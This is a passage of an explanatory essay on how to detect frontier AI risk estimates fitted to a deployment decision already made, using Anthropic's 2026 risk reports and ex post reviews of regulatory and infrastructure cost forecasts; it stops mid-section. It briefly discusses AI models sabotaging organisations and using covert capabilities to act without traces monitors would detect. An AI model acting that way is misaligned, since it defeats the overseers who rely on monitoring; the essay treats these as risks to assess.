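# Detecting risk estimates fitted to a deployment decision already made

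## What a fitted risk estimate is and where the room for fitting lies

Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence, such as the large language models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers accept that such a system might help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself sabotage an organisation that relies on it. So before a company releases a new system or uses it heavily internally, someone has to judge how dangerous it is. That person usually works for the company, which usually wants to release the system. An outside reader of the published judgement then has to work out whether it informed the company's decision or merely supports it.

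Developers set out such judgements in two kinds of document. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry; carmakers, hospitals and others adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into a scope, objectives, arguments that the system meets the objectives, and evidence for those arguments. The developer writes the case before the decision, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides, presuming the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A *risk report* is a developer's published assessment of how much risk its systems pose, given their abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February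 2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, and Anthropic plans to publish a new one every three to six months.

Either document leads to a *risk estimate*, a number, range or label such as "very low" that states how likely or how large a harm is. The estimate matters because rules and policies set *limits*, levels of risk or capability above which they call for delay or costly safeguards. Limits can be numerical. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. AI companies mostly define limits by what a model can do instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, sets one limit at models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

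A *fitted estimate* is a risk estimate whose inputs, method or scope the author chose, knowingly or not, because they support a decision already preferred. Safety cases are prone to fitting because of when they are written. Feakins and colleagues complain that frontier AI developers tend to write them to justify a system already built, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its design. They warn of "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion.

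How companies divide up the work also affects the room for fitting. Under Anthropic's current policy, its own experts draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They also propose changes to the policy, including its limits, for the board to approve. As counterweights, at least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with oversight duties at the company, can demand an outside review. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports add transparency but "still largely rely on self-reporting". This arrangement is evidence of an opportunity to fit estimates, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

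### The structure of a risk estimate

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives an unusually explicit form for the risk from misalignment, meaning roughly a model's pursuit of ends that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, quotes the scheme. Anthropic sorts misalignment into kinds, factors the risk from each kind into three terms, and adds up:

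risk = sum over kinds of (chance it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm not prevented)

Anthropic's estimate sums the risk from three kinds of misalignment: misalignment the company already has reason to believe exists, unknown misalignment that would show across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions. Anthropic describes the terms in words rather than numbers. It argues that known misalignment does little expected harm and that safeguards would probably catch it. It considers broad unknown misalignment very unlikely, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it exists. To cover what the sum leaves out, Anthropic also claims that the eight pathways to catastrophe it examined are enough and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

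Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, true by definition and helpful only if somebody can measure its terms. The terms also depend on one another. Much of the argument assumes that the models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act without leaving traces that monitors would detect. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims fail if this one does. Multiplying several small terms gives a very small product, but a single mistake could make all of them larger at once.

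The August report does give numbers for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a weapon, once it exists, is used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk per actor between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500, a 400-fold range. The overall estimates he reports span the same factor, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, and asks how many actors there are, since the risk per actor has to be multiplied by that number.

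Such figures are the exception. When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, it wrote in its policy's public log that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). But the conclusions in the first report are verbal labels. Sabotage by AI models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons were each rated "very low but not negligible", automated research was rated "very low", and novel weapons were rated "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A few months earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had also concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Mowshowitz remarks that nobody has strictly defined "very low" against "low" or "medium".

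### Five small changes

Small adjustments to each input can be enough to change a risk estimate. Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance that its new system contributes to a catastrophic attack, and its policy limits that chance to 1 in 10,000.

| Factor (all values invented) | First draft | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year to misuse the system | 20 | 10 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 0.2 | 0.1 |
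| Share of those that yield a working weapon | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Share of weapons that someone uses | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Share of uses that end in catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **Expected catastrophes a year** | **0.002 (1 in 500)** | **0.0000625 (1 in 16,000)** |

The first draft of the estimate is twenty times the limit. Halving each of the five factors divides the estimate by 2⁵, or 32, and the system passes. Reviewers would probably accept each halved value, because it is hard to know whether ten people a year will try or twenty. Cutting each factor by about 45% is enough to close the twentyfold gap. Splitting the same risk into more factors makes the change needed in each one smaller and easier to hide. With ten factors, a cut of 26% in each would be enough.

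The halved estimate is also fragile in ways a reviewer can measure. The conclusion changes if the assumed number of attempts reaches 16 a year, the *switching value* for that assumption, which is still below the first draft's 20. A *multiverse analysis* recomputes a result under every defensible combination of choices to see where the published figure falls. Here, five factors with two defensible values each give 32 combinations, and only one passes.

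### Where a preference can enter

Fitting is most visible in the arithmetic on the inputs, but the author first decides which harms, systems and routes to harm to count, and that choice may matter more. Anthropic's February report covers four categories of catastrophe, and the company gives criteria for the choice, including high potential damage, a clear role for AI, and plausibility in the light of history. Neither that report nor August's treats cyberattacks as a separate category, an omission Mowshowitz finds odd. The boundary within a category can also change. In February, Anthropic's sabotage scenario included harm from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes settings; the August version, on Mowshowitz's reading, excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower definition may well be cleaner, but it also leaves less risk to count.

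An author can also fit an estimate through choices of method that look technical. One is whether to estimate *absolute* risk or *marginal* risk, which is what the company's systems add to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. Marginal risk can be tiny even when absolute risk is alarming. Anthropic commits to discussing both, and its policy requires the board and the Trust to explicitly approve a report when the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, so the company evidently sees the danger of relying on that argument. No such rule covers how finely to split the chain, whether to treat its links as independent, or which end of a range to carry forward.

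A risk report can also omit relevant evidence. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this traffic included 133 million exchanges and involved about 50,000 people. Anthropic's February report, published during this period, did not consider those platforms. In August, the company retrospectively raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It also had one of its own models compare the August draft with internal documents, and published the model's criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

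Labels also leave room for fitting, since an author can change the label without changing the evidence. In August Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Yet the company added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower label, and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. According to The Next Web, senior people inside the company argued both ways. Here the company used its discretion against its apparent interest, but the same discretion could keep a label from rising. Summaries leave room too, because they can omit caveats. Deep in the February report, Anthropic attaches a caveat to its finding of low risk: its own work may be accelerating AI development elsewhere, with effects it finds hard to analyse.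 The corresponding sentence in the executive summary omits this caveat.

Finally, the author can leave the estimate alone and move the limit. Anthropic's limit for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since a revision in May 2026, it has applied to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report concedes that current models may give relevant actors significant uplift but finds that they do not meet the new definition. Anthropic explained the change as a way to "better track the threat model of concern", and that may be right, since a limit should not apply to harmless systems. But a reader who saw only the verdict "below the limit" would not learn that the wording had changed less than three months before. Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite any limit that a model crosses in a seemingly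 harmless way, but also to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses no limit.

Vague limits make it easier to fit a risk estimate to a decision already made. In February, Anthropic admitted that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to conclude that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier limit on automated research.

### Four ways to arrive at a figure that is too low

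Suppose the real risk in the invented example is 1 in 500 and the company publishes 1 in 16,000. The discrepancy could have arisen in at least four ways.

The plainest is deliberate shading. The analyst believes that a fifth of attempts get past the safeguards and writes down a tenth.

An analyst can fit an estimate without lying, through *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a wanted conclusion, often without noticing. It usually works through *asymmetric scrutiny*, checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Suppose an analyst gets 1 in 500, feels that this cannot be right, and rechecks the inputs. The analyst finds that the figure for attempts includes some pranksters and that the figure for working weapons ignores a difficult production step. Every correction is sincere, and several are improvements. The bias comes from stopping when the product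 drops below the limit, without looking for inputs that were too optimistic. If many analysts work like this, their results show *bunching*, an excess of reported values just on the favourable side of the limit.

A *selection effect* produces estimates that are too low even when the people who make them are unbiased, because only cases with favourable estimates go ahead. Suppose a company has several systems, each with a true risk of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the limit. Its team estimates each risk honestly but misses by a factor of three, too high half the time and too low the other half. The company shelves the systems estimated at about 1 in 1,700 and releases those estimated at 1 in 15,000. Every released system then has a published estimate that is a third of its true risk.

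The remaining explanation is honest error. If mistakes were independent and as likely to raise a factor as to lower it, all five factors would be too low only once in 32 times, so a long run of favourable inputs is worth checking. But mistakes are often not independent, and a blind spot shared by everyone involved can lower all five factors in good faith. The contractor platforms look like an example. The flag that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody could have found the traffic without going back to raw transcripts, and the company published the failure itself. An outsider who found the omission first, without knowing that history, could easily have taken it for concealment.

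An estimate counts as fitted here only if it results from deliberate shading or motivated reasoning. A selection effect calls for a statistical correction to the estimates for systems that were deployed, and an honest error calls for better information. Neither remedy does much about an author who keeps adjusting the estimate until it gives the answer they want.

### When the fitted figure is right

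A fitted estimate can still be correct. Suppose an analyst doubles each of five accurate factors to be cautious, inflating their product 32-fold. A colleague who then halves all five to protect a launch date has a bad reason for the change but restores the correct estimate. The preference for release may also come from evidence, since people who have worked with a system for months and found it harmless will want to release it. A poorly supported estimate can be correct too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for those risks. That finding is about Anthropic's argument and leaves open how large the risk is.

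A reviewer should care anyway, because fitting destroys the information that the estimate was supposed to provide. Suppose an honest procedure passes nine in ten safe systems and two in ten dangerous ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by four and a half. A procedure that adjusts its inputs until the system passes will pass nearly all of both, so a pass should leave readers believing what they believed before they opened the document, though the document may have reassured them. The limit also stops working, because the same habits will let a dangerous system through when one arrives.

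A reviewer usually cannot prove outright that an estimate was fitted, but can find signs of it. The strength of a sign is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the sign is in a fitted estimate than in one that was not fitted. If a pattern appeared in 60% of fitted estimates and 20% of others, its ratio would be 3, and finding it would raise a reviewer's suspicion from 20% to about 43%. A pattern that honest authors produce just as often has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence of fitting, however bad it looks.

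### The cost-benefit test

Estimating ratios like these requires comparing risk estimates with what later happened, and there is almost no such data for AI catastrophes. If the true risk in the example is 1 in 500 a year, there is still about a 98% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, during which the published estimate of 1 in 16,000 would seem accurate.

However, Anthropic's reports also make cost-benefit claims, which people have long practice in checking. In February Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do a number of potentially beneficial things. Its policy now requires each report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and in August the company claimed to pass again. Mowshowitz replied, "They would think that." In the February test, Anthropic totaled neither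 the benefits nor the costs. It listed benefits, including discounts for nonprofits, safety methods that other developers have adopted, and advice to policymakers. It wrote that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages and at other times reasons informally about costs. Anthropic also expects the benefits section to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise, so its argument would depend more on the benefits, which are harder to measure than the costs, when the stakes were higher.

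Government agencies have published numerical judgements of the same kind for decades. A *regulatory impact analysis* is an agency's forecast of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule, and that agency generally wants the rule. The forecast is *ex ante*, made before the rule takes effect. For some rules, researchers have recalculated the costs and benefits *ex post*, after the rule took effect, using observed outcomes.

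## Checking forecasts against outcomes: ex post reviews of regulatory cost-benefit analyses

American federal agencies have had to write regulatory impact analyses for major rules since 1981, so researchers have decades of forecasts to check. In *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, Harrington and Morgenstern (2004) distinguish content tests from outcome tests. A *content test* uses only the information the analysts had, for instance to check whether they considered alternatives to the rule. An *outcome test* compares the forecast with what happened. Because an author can build a thorough document around a wrong number, outcome tests seem the natural way to catch a fitted estimate. Agencies usually have no duty or incentive to run them, and independent researchers have done most of the detailed ones. These studies give a fair idea of how wrong forecasts can be, but they rarely establish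 why the forecasts were wrong.

### How an ex post review works

A reviewer first has to decide which forecast to check, because agencies revise them. For the phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, an analysis from 1986 overestimated costs and one from 1988 was more accurate. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, treated the earlier analysis as the relevant one because it had more influence on the American decision to sign the treaty governing the phase-out. Anyone asking whether an estimate informed a decision should likewise check the estimate the decision-makers had, even if a better one appeared later.

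The reviewer then measures what happened. Companies tend to keep their compliance costs confidential, so researchers often make do with surveys, expert opinion and partial data. Rules that let companies trade pollution permits are easier to study, since the permits have a market price.

The hardest step is estimating what would have happened without the rule, because nobody can observe it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forecast the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide from power plants, it did not foresee that railway deregulation and other outside developments would cut emissions by about two million tons anyway. Crediting those tons to the rule would overstate its effect. One remedy is to use a comparison group. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a study by Gray and Shadbegian that compared pulp and paper mills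 covered by an EPA rule with mills outside it. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the amount the EPA had forecast. Releases of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half the forecast amount, and particulate pollution did not fall significantly. Even a comparison group can mislead if the two sets of firms compete, because a rule that burdens one set also changes how the other behaves.

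Finally, the reviewer splits the error in the cost forecast between quantity and unit cost. The total cost of a pollution rule is the quantity of pollution removed times the cost of removing each unit, and a forecast can be wrong about either. Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with an invented rule for an industry that the agency believes has 100 plants. Three of their possible outcomes are below.

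| | Forecast | Compliance is cheaper | Plants were already cleaner | Several errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant before the rule | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant after the rule | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$20m** | **$10m** | **$20m** | **$20m** |
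| Total reduction | 7,500 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Most people who say that agencies overestimate costs are thinking of the case where compliance turns out cheaper than forecast. In the other two cases, the forecast of total cost is exactly right, but the rule removes far less pollution than promised. In the last one, the agency was wrong about the number of plants, their emissions and the cost per plant, but the errors cancelled. A reviewer who compared only total costs would judge both forecasts accurate. Errors can cancel in the same way in any estimate that multiplies several factors, including a catastrophic-risk estimate built from attempts, successes and uses.

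### What the reviews found

Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an agency forecast and a detailed ex post study, and ended up with 25. Most came from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They counted a forecast as accurate if the ex post figure fell within its stated range, or within 25% of a single-figure forecast. By that standard, agencies overestimated total costs for 12 rules, were accurate for five and underestimated them for two. There was too little evidence to judge the other six. The abstract says that six forecasts were too low, but six is the count for unit costs. The journal version, published under the same title (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 rules and reports that agencies overestimated total costs for 14 and underestimated them for three.

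In the 1999 version, total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules achieved less than the agencies expected. Agencies overestimated the quantity of pollution removed for nine rules and underestimated it for four, while the EPA and OSHA overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. After OSHA set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than forecast, even though OSHA had underestimated the unit cost. This was mainly because many plants did not fully comply. High costs can discourage compliance, so an agency that underestimates the unit cost may overestimate the total.

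Sometimes the rule that took effect differed from the one in the forecast. The EPA expected its 1986 ban on the pesticide dinoseb to cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. It then let some of them use another pesticide, paraquat, which was more cost-effective, and the farmers saved around $400,000 a year. Paraquat also harms the environment, so the benefits of the ban shrank too.

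Later reviews found smaller average errors. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports that in 2005 the White House's Office of Management and Budget compared forecast and actual costs for 40 rules. Agencies had overestimated 16, underestimated 12 and got 12 about right. Morgenstern's 2018 review drew on nine new case studies, with 34 comparisons across 24 regulations, and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Some individual errors were very large. Under a rule requiring renewable fuel, prices for tradable credits exceeded the EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and 2014. Speculation probably contributed to those peaks, but even typical prices implied costs well above the forecast. The EPA had not allowed for delays in developing advanced biofuels, or for how hard it was to predict demand and prices.

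*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules and focuses more on the sources of forecasting errors than on their direction. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had expected. A forecast that assumes the wrong method of compliance can still come close to the actual total cost, but only by luck. Few of the 28 studies could be used to assess total cost, because their data covered only one state, one type of plant or one part of the expense.

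None of these collections is a random sample. Researchers study rules that have good data, so 11 of Fraas and colleagues' 28 studies concern a single programme for trading sulphur dioxide permits. Morgenstern's project set out to examine whole classes of rules, which would have reduced the problem, but could not get the data and chose proposals from researchers instead. The samples also overlap, so agreement among ten surveys is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent ones. The reviewers often have ties to the agency whose work they check. The EPA partly funded the 1999 study, and Simpson worked at its economics centre, as did two of the three people who wrote the 2021 review. These ties don't discredit the findings, but an ex post estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the rule, and a reviewer's preferences can shape those assumptions too.

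### Why average error does not reveal motive

An agency that wants to issue a rule has a reason to understate its costs. The Office of Management and Budget raised this suspicion in 1998, but Harrington and colleagues rejected it for the EPA and OSHA because those agencies tended to overestimate total costs. Their evidence shows that any deliberate understatement was too small to outweigh the factors that raised the estimates, but it doesn't rule out understatement altogether. Suppose a rule will really cost $100 million, and an honest analyst who ignores future innovation would forecast $140 million. A colleague who wants the rule trims the forecast by 15%, to $119 million. A later reviewer would find the estimate 19% too high, count it as accurate under the 25% standard, and see no sign that it had been trimmed.

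Agencies can overestimate the cost of a rule for several honest reasons. The law often requires a regulator to name a technology that companies could use to comply, so analysts price equipment that already exists. Companies then use something cheaper if they can find it. An agency that expects a court challenge may deliberately publish an upper bound, as the EPA's office for industrial water pollution routinely did. Agencies also soften rules in the last days before issuing them and do not always update the cost estimate.

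Regulators also tend to overestimate costs because companies check their work. A company facing a rule will complain if the agency has underestimated the rule's costs, but nobody has much reason to report an overestimate. OSHA's analysis of its formaldehyde rule contained an error that made the rule look too expensive, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that OSHA would have corrected the error if it had made the rule look cheap. A frontier AI company faces no comparable opponent when it estimates catastrophic risk. The people who would be harmed mostly don't know that a particular estimate concerns them, and they lack the data to dispute it. Regulators' tendency to overestimate costs is therefore a poor reason to expect AI developers to overestimate risks.

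Overstated benefits serve an agency's interest, but they don't by themselves show fitting, because many come from the same quantity errors that inflate cost estimates. If a rule delivers 30% less pollution reduction than forecast, and each ton brings $3 of benefit at a cost of $2, then costs and benefits both fall by 30% and the ratio of benefits to costs stays at 1.5. An error that overstates benefits without overstating costs is more suspicious. The EPA's forecast for vehicle inspection programmes slightly underestimated repair costs and greatly overestimated how much the repairs would cut emissions. Both errors favoured the rule, though among 25 rules a few will show this pattern by chance.

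### Skewed costs and misleading ratios

Simpson argues that the usual evidence does not even establish that cost forecasts are biased. Reviewers tend to count how many forecasts were too high or average the ratio of forecast to actual cost, and both measures can indicate bias where there is none.

Counting overestimates and underestimates fails as a test of bias when costs are skewed. A total cost is a product of uncertain factors, and products tend to have a long upper tail because occasionally every factor is large at once. Simpson's simplest example multiplies two independent numbers, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average product is 0.25, but about 60% of products are smaller, so a forecaster who always predicted 0.25 would be right on average but too high most of the time.

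Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost also fails, because it makes unbiased forecasts look too high. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts the expected cost, 100. The ratio is 2 if the actual cost is 50 and ⅔ if it is 150. The average ratio is 1⅓, so the agency appears to overestimate by a third. If some actual costs are close to zero, the average ratio can become enormous.

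For a better test, Simpson fitted a line relating forecasts to later estimates. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Using 18 rules from the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, Simpson found an intercept of −0.09 and a slope of 0.95, and could not reject the hypothesis that forecasts were unbiased. This is only weak evidence that they were. The standard error on the slope is 0.08, so the data are compatible with slopes from under 0.8 to over 1.1, and only one EPA rule had usable totals for both dates. Simpson was more struck by the inaccuracy of the forecasts, which ranged from about a fifth of the later estimate to 11 times it.

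The skew is far more extreme for catastrophes. If a system has a 1 in 500 chance of causing one each year, a correct estimate of the expected harm will exceed the actual harm in 499 years out of 500. An estimate of no harm, the most likely outcome, would be right almost every year but would badly understate the risk.

### Error or deception in public works

Roads, railways and bridges are a closer parallel to AI releases than regulations are, because the people who produce the estimate usually want the project and nobody with inside knowledge wants to stop it. Harrington and colleagues noted that a regulator and the companies it regulates are opponents, whereas a government agency and its contractors both want a bigger programme and little attention to rising costs.

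Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in 20 countries, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Planners had underestimated costs in 86% of the projects, and actual costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

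Promoters object that early estimates are inevitably rough and that projects change. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the decision relied on the early estimate, and that promoters often leave out foreseeable items, such as safety and environmental work, until the project is under way. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, its prospectus called 10% a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the company presented the best possible outcome as the expected one.

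They then used the pattern of the overruns to try to distinguish error from deception. They argued that honest mistakes should scatter around zero and shrink as forecasters gain experience and better methods. The overruns did not scatter around zero, and they were about as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the start. They doubted that optimism could explain this, because a whole profession would have had to deceive itself for decades without learning. The remaining explanation was incentives, since underestimating costs gets projects approved and the penalties are small. They concluded that lying was the best explanation but conceded that they had not conclusively proved it. Earlier interviews, in which planners admitted adjusting forecasts to please their superiors, gave the conclusion some support.

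*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that a pattern of cost overruns doesn't prove the forecasts were biased, because a selection effect can produce the same pattern from unbiased forecasts. Decision-makers who prefer projects with low forecast costs will disproportionately pick those whose costs were underestimated. Overestimates go unnoticed because projects that look too expensive don't get built.

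Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated how large the effect of selection could be, using the 461 road and rail investments that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. When only a tenth of the candidates could be selected, errors of 40% produced cost overruns of almost 40%. Studies of real projects have found average overruns from 0% to 50%, so selection could account for overruns of that size without any lying.

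Selection also weakens much of the other evidence that promoters deliberately lower their cost estimates. Overruns may persist despite experience if forecasts stay noisy and competition stays stiff. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that rail overruns exceed road overruns partly because rail projects more often have to win a vote or a competition, which rewards low estimates. But Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a stricter cutoff makes the selection effect larger, so stiffer competition would produce bigger overruns even among honest forecasters. Projects are therefore likely to overrun on average whether or not promoters lower their estimates deliberately, and the likelihood ratio of such an overrun as evidence of fitting can't be far above 1 unless the overrun is too large for noise and selection to explain.

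Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception. Their own explanation, selection, produces a bias only if the estimates influence the choice. Some studies of Swedish and Norwegian roads found little or no sign that benefit-cost ratios affected which projects went ahead. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that cost alone almost always matters, since money is scarce. If the files show that a company had settled on a release before anyone estimated the risk, the estimate cannot have influenced that choice, and a reviewer can rule out selection as an innocent explanation for a low figure.

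Selection explains how the gap first appears among honest forecasters, but not why they would keep publishing uncorrected figures for 70 years. A forecaster who knows that past projects overran by 28% can add 28% to the next budget, whatever caused the overruns. Flyvbjerg later put more weight on self-deception. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) reports that he and Bester now blame planners' over-optimism, the explanation he had rejected in 2002. If planners are over-optimistic because they want the project, their estimates still count as fitted.

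### A selection effect with honest risk estimates

In the earlier example of selection, released AI systems were three times riskier than estimated. The gap grows when estimates scatter more widely. Suppose a company assesses 300 systems, each with a true 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The company's team is honest but imprecise, and estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000 for 100 of the systems, 1 in 1,000 for another 100, and 1 in 100 for the rest. Company policy forbids releasing any system with an estimated risk above 1 in 5,000.

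Only the 100 systems estimated at 1 in 10,000 pass. Each is ten times riskier than its estimate and five times over the limit, though nobody deliberately lowered an estimate. The team's 300 estimates average 37 in 10,000, nearly four times the true risk, so anyone who checked them all would call the team too cautious. But the public sees only the estimates for released systems.

Tightening the limit would not fix the estimates. If the team sometimes estimated a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the company lowered its limit to 1 in 50,000, the few systems that passed would be a hundred times riskier than estimated. A stricter limit helps when systems differ in their true risk, because those that pass will be safer on average, but the gap between estimated and true risk still widens.

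The better remedy is to correct each estimate before comparing it with the limit. A team that knew how widely its estimates scattered, and how risky such systems usually are, would move every extreme estimate towards the usual risk. Here it would report 1 in 1,000 for all 300 systems and release none. If systems with a corrected estimate of 1 in 10,000 do have that risk on average, choosing systems with low estimates introduces no bias.

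A reviewer can also ask to see the systems that failed assessment. In the example, a company that selects honestly shelves two systems for every one it releases. If a company has released every system it assessed, selection cannot explain its low estimates. This does not prove that the company fitted its estimates to the decision, since it may have dropped risky designs before anyone recorded an estimate, or added safeguards until a system passed.

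Selection starts to become fitting when the company repeats the estimate and keeps the answer it likes. If the team assesses a single system up to three times, independently, and stops as soon as it gets 1 in 10,000, the system has a 70% chance of passing instead of 33%, even though each assessment is honest. Something similar can happen within one assessment. Harrington and colleagues describe research on large projects whose planners choose each component for its low estimated cost, which makes the total too low even if each estimate was unbiased. A developer that picks the safeguards that scored best in noisy tests and reports those scores will overestimate its protection in the same way.

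### What carries over to rare catastrophes

All these reviews depend on observed outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare to provide enough of them, even when many systems are in use. If the 100 released systems in the earlier example have independent risks, and each has a true annual risk of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that a year passes without a catastrophe. If the published 1 in 10,000 were correct, the chance would be 99%. A year without a catastrophe therefore favours the published figure by only 1.1 to 1. Ten such years with all 100 systems in use would favour it by about 2.5 to 1, even though it understates the risk tenfold. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the published figure, but it would come too late for a better estimate to help prevent it.

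Fraas and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem, since they could seldom learn a rule's total cost. They looked instead at the claims behind the total: how companies complied, what permits or products cost, and the cost per unit of compliance. They rated every study's data and methods for each of these claims and for total cost. This let them identify where the EPA's reasoning had gone wrong even when they didn't know how far off its final figure was.

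Risk estimates for AI contain intermediate claims of this kind. Suppose a developer assumes that a tenth of serious attempts at misuse get past its safeguards, when the real share is a fifth. If testers make 200 realistic attempts and 40 succeed, that result is more than 7,000 times as probable under the real share as under the assumed one. A few weeks of testing can settle a claim about one factor, while decades of waiting for outcomes would barely test the product of all the factors. Some claims can be checked without statistics, such as the claim that safeguards run on all the traffic they are supposed to cover, which was false for Anthropic's contractor platforms.

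However, an intermediate test covers only one step in the chain of events, and testers may be less patient or less skilled than real attackers. The share of weapons that someone would use and the share of uses that would end in catastrophe will remain guesses. An author who wants a low total and expects reviewers to check the measurable factors can estimate those accurately and choose optimistic guesses for the rest.

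## The same question answered by people who want different answers

A reviewer who can't wait for outcomes can compare two estimates of the same thing by people who want opposite answers. A gap between the estimates must come from differences in the estimators' preferences, training or information, or from luck. An experimenter can isolate the effect of preference by giving everyone the same data and assigning preferences at random. A change of government creates a less controlled version of this experiment. The new administration inherits its predecessor's regulatory impact analysis, often wants the opposite conclusion, and has to publish its own analysis.

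### A $264 billion reversal on fuel economy

In 2016 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that the benefits of stricter fuel-economy standards for cars built from 2022 to 2025 would far exceed the costs. In 2018, after Donald Trump had succeeded Barack Obama as president, the same agencies proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level, and found that the stricter ones would cost more than they were worth. The estimated value of the stricter standards fell from a net gain of $87.6 billion to a net loss of $176.2 billion. *Flawed Analyses of US Auto Fuel Economy Standards* (Bento, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018) examines the two analyses in detail.

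The agencies' estimate of total benefits rose from $190 billion to $326 billion, but their estimate of costs rose much more, from $102 billion to $502 billion. Most of the increase in benefits came from doubling the assumed *rebound effect*, the extra driving that people do when each mile takes less fuel. Extra driving benefits the driver but also causes crashes, so doubling the effect raised both benefits and costs and hardly changed the net result. It also doubled the number of road deaths that the agencies expected the freeze to prevent by reducing this driving, which were part of a total of 12,700 prevented deaths.

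Other changes moved the net result a great deal.

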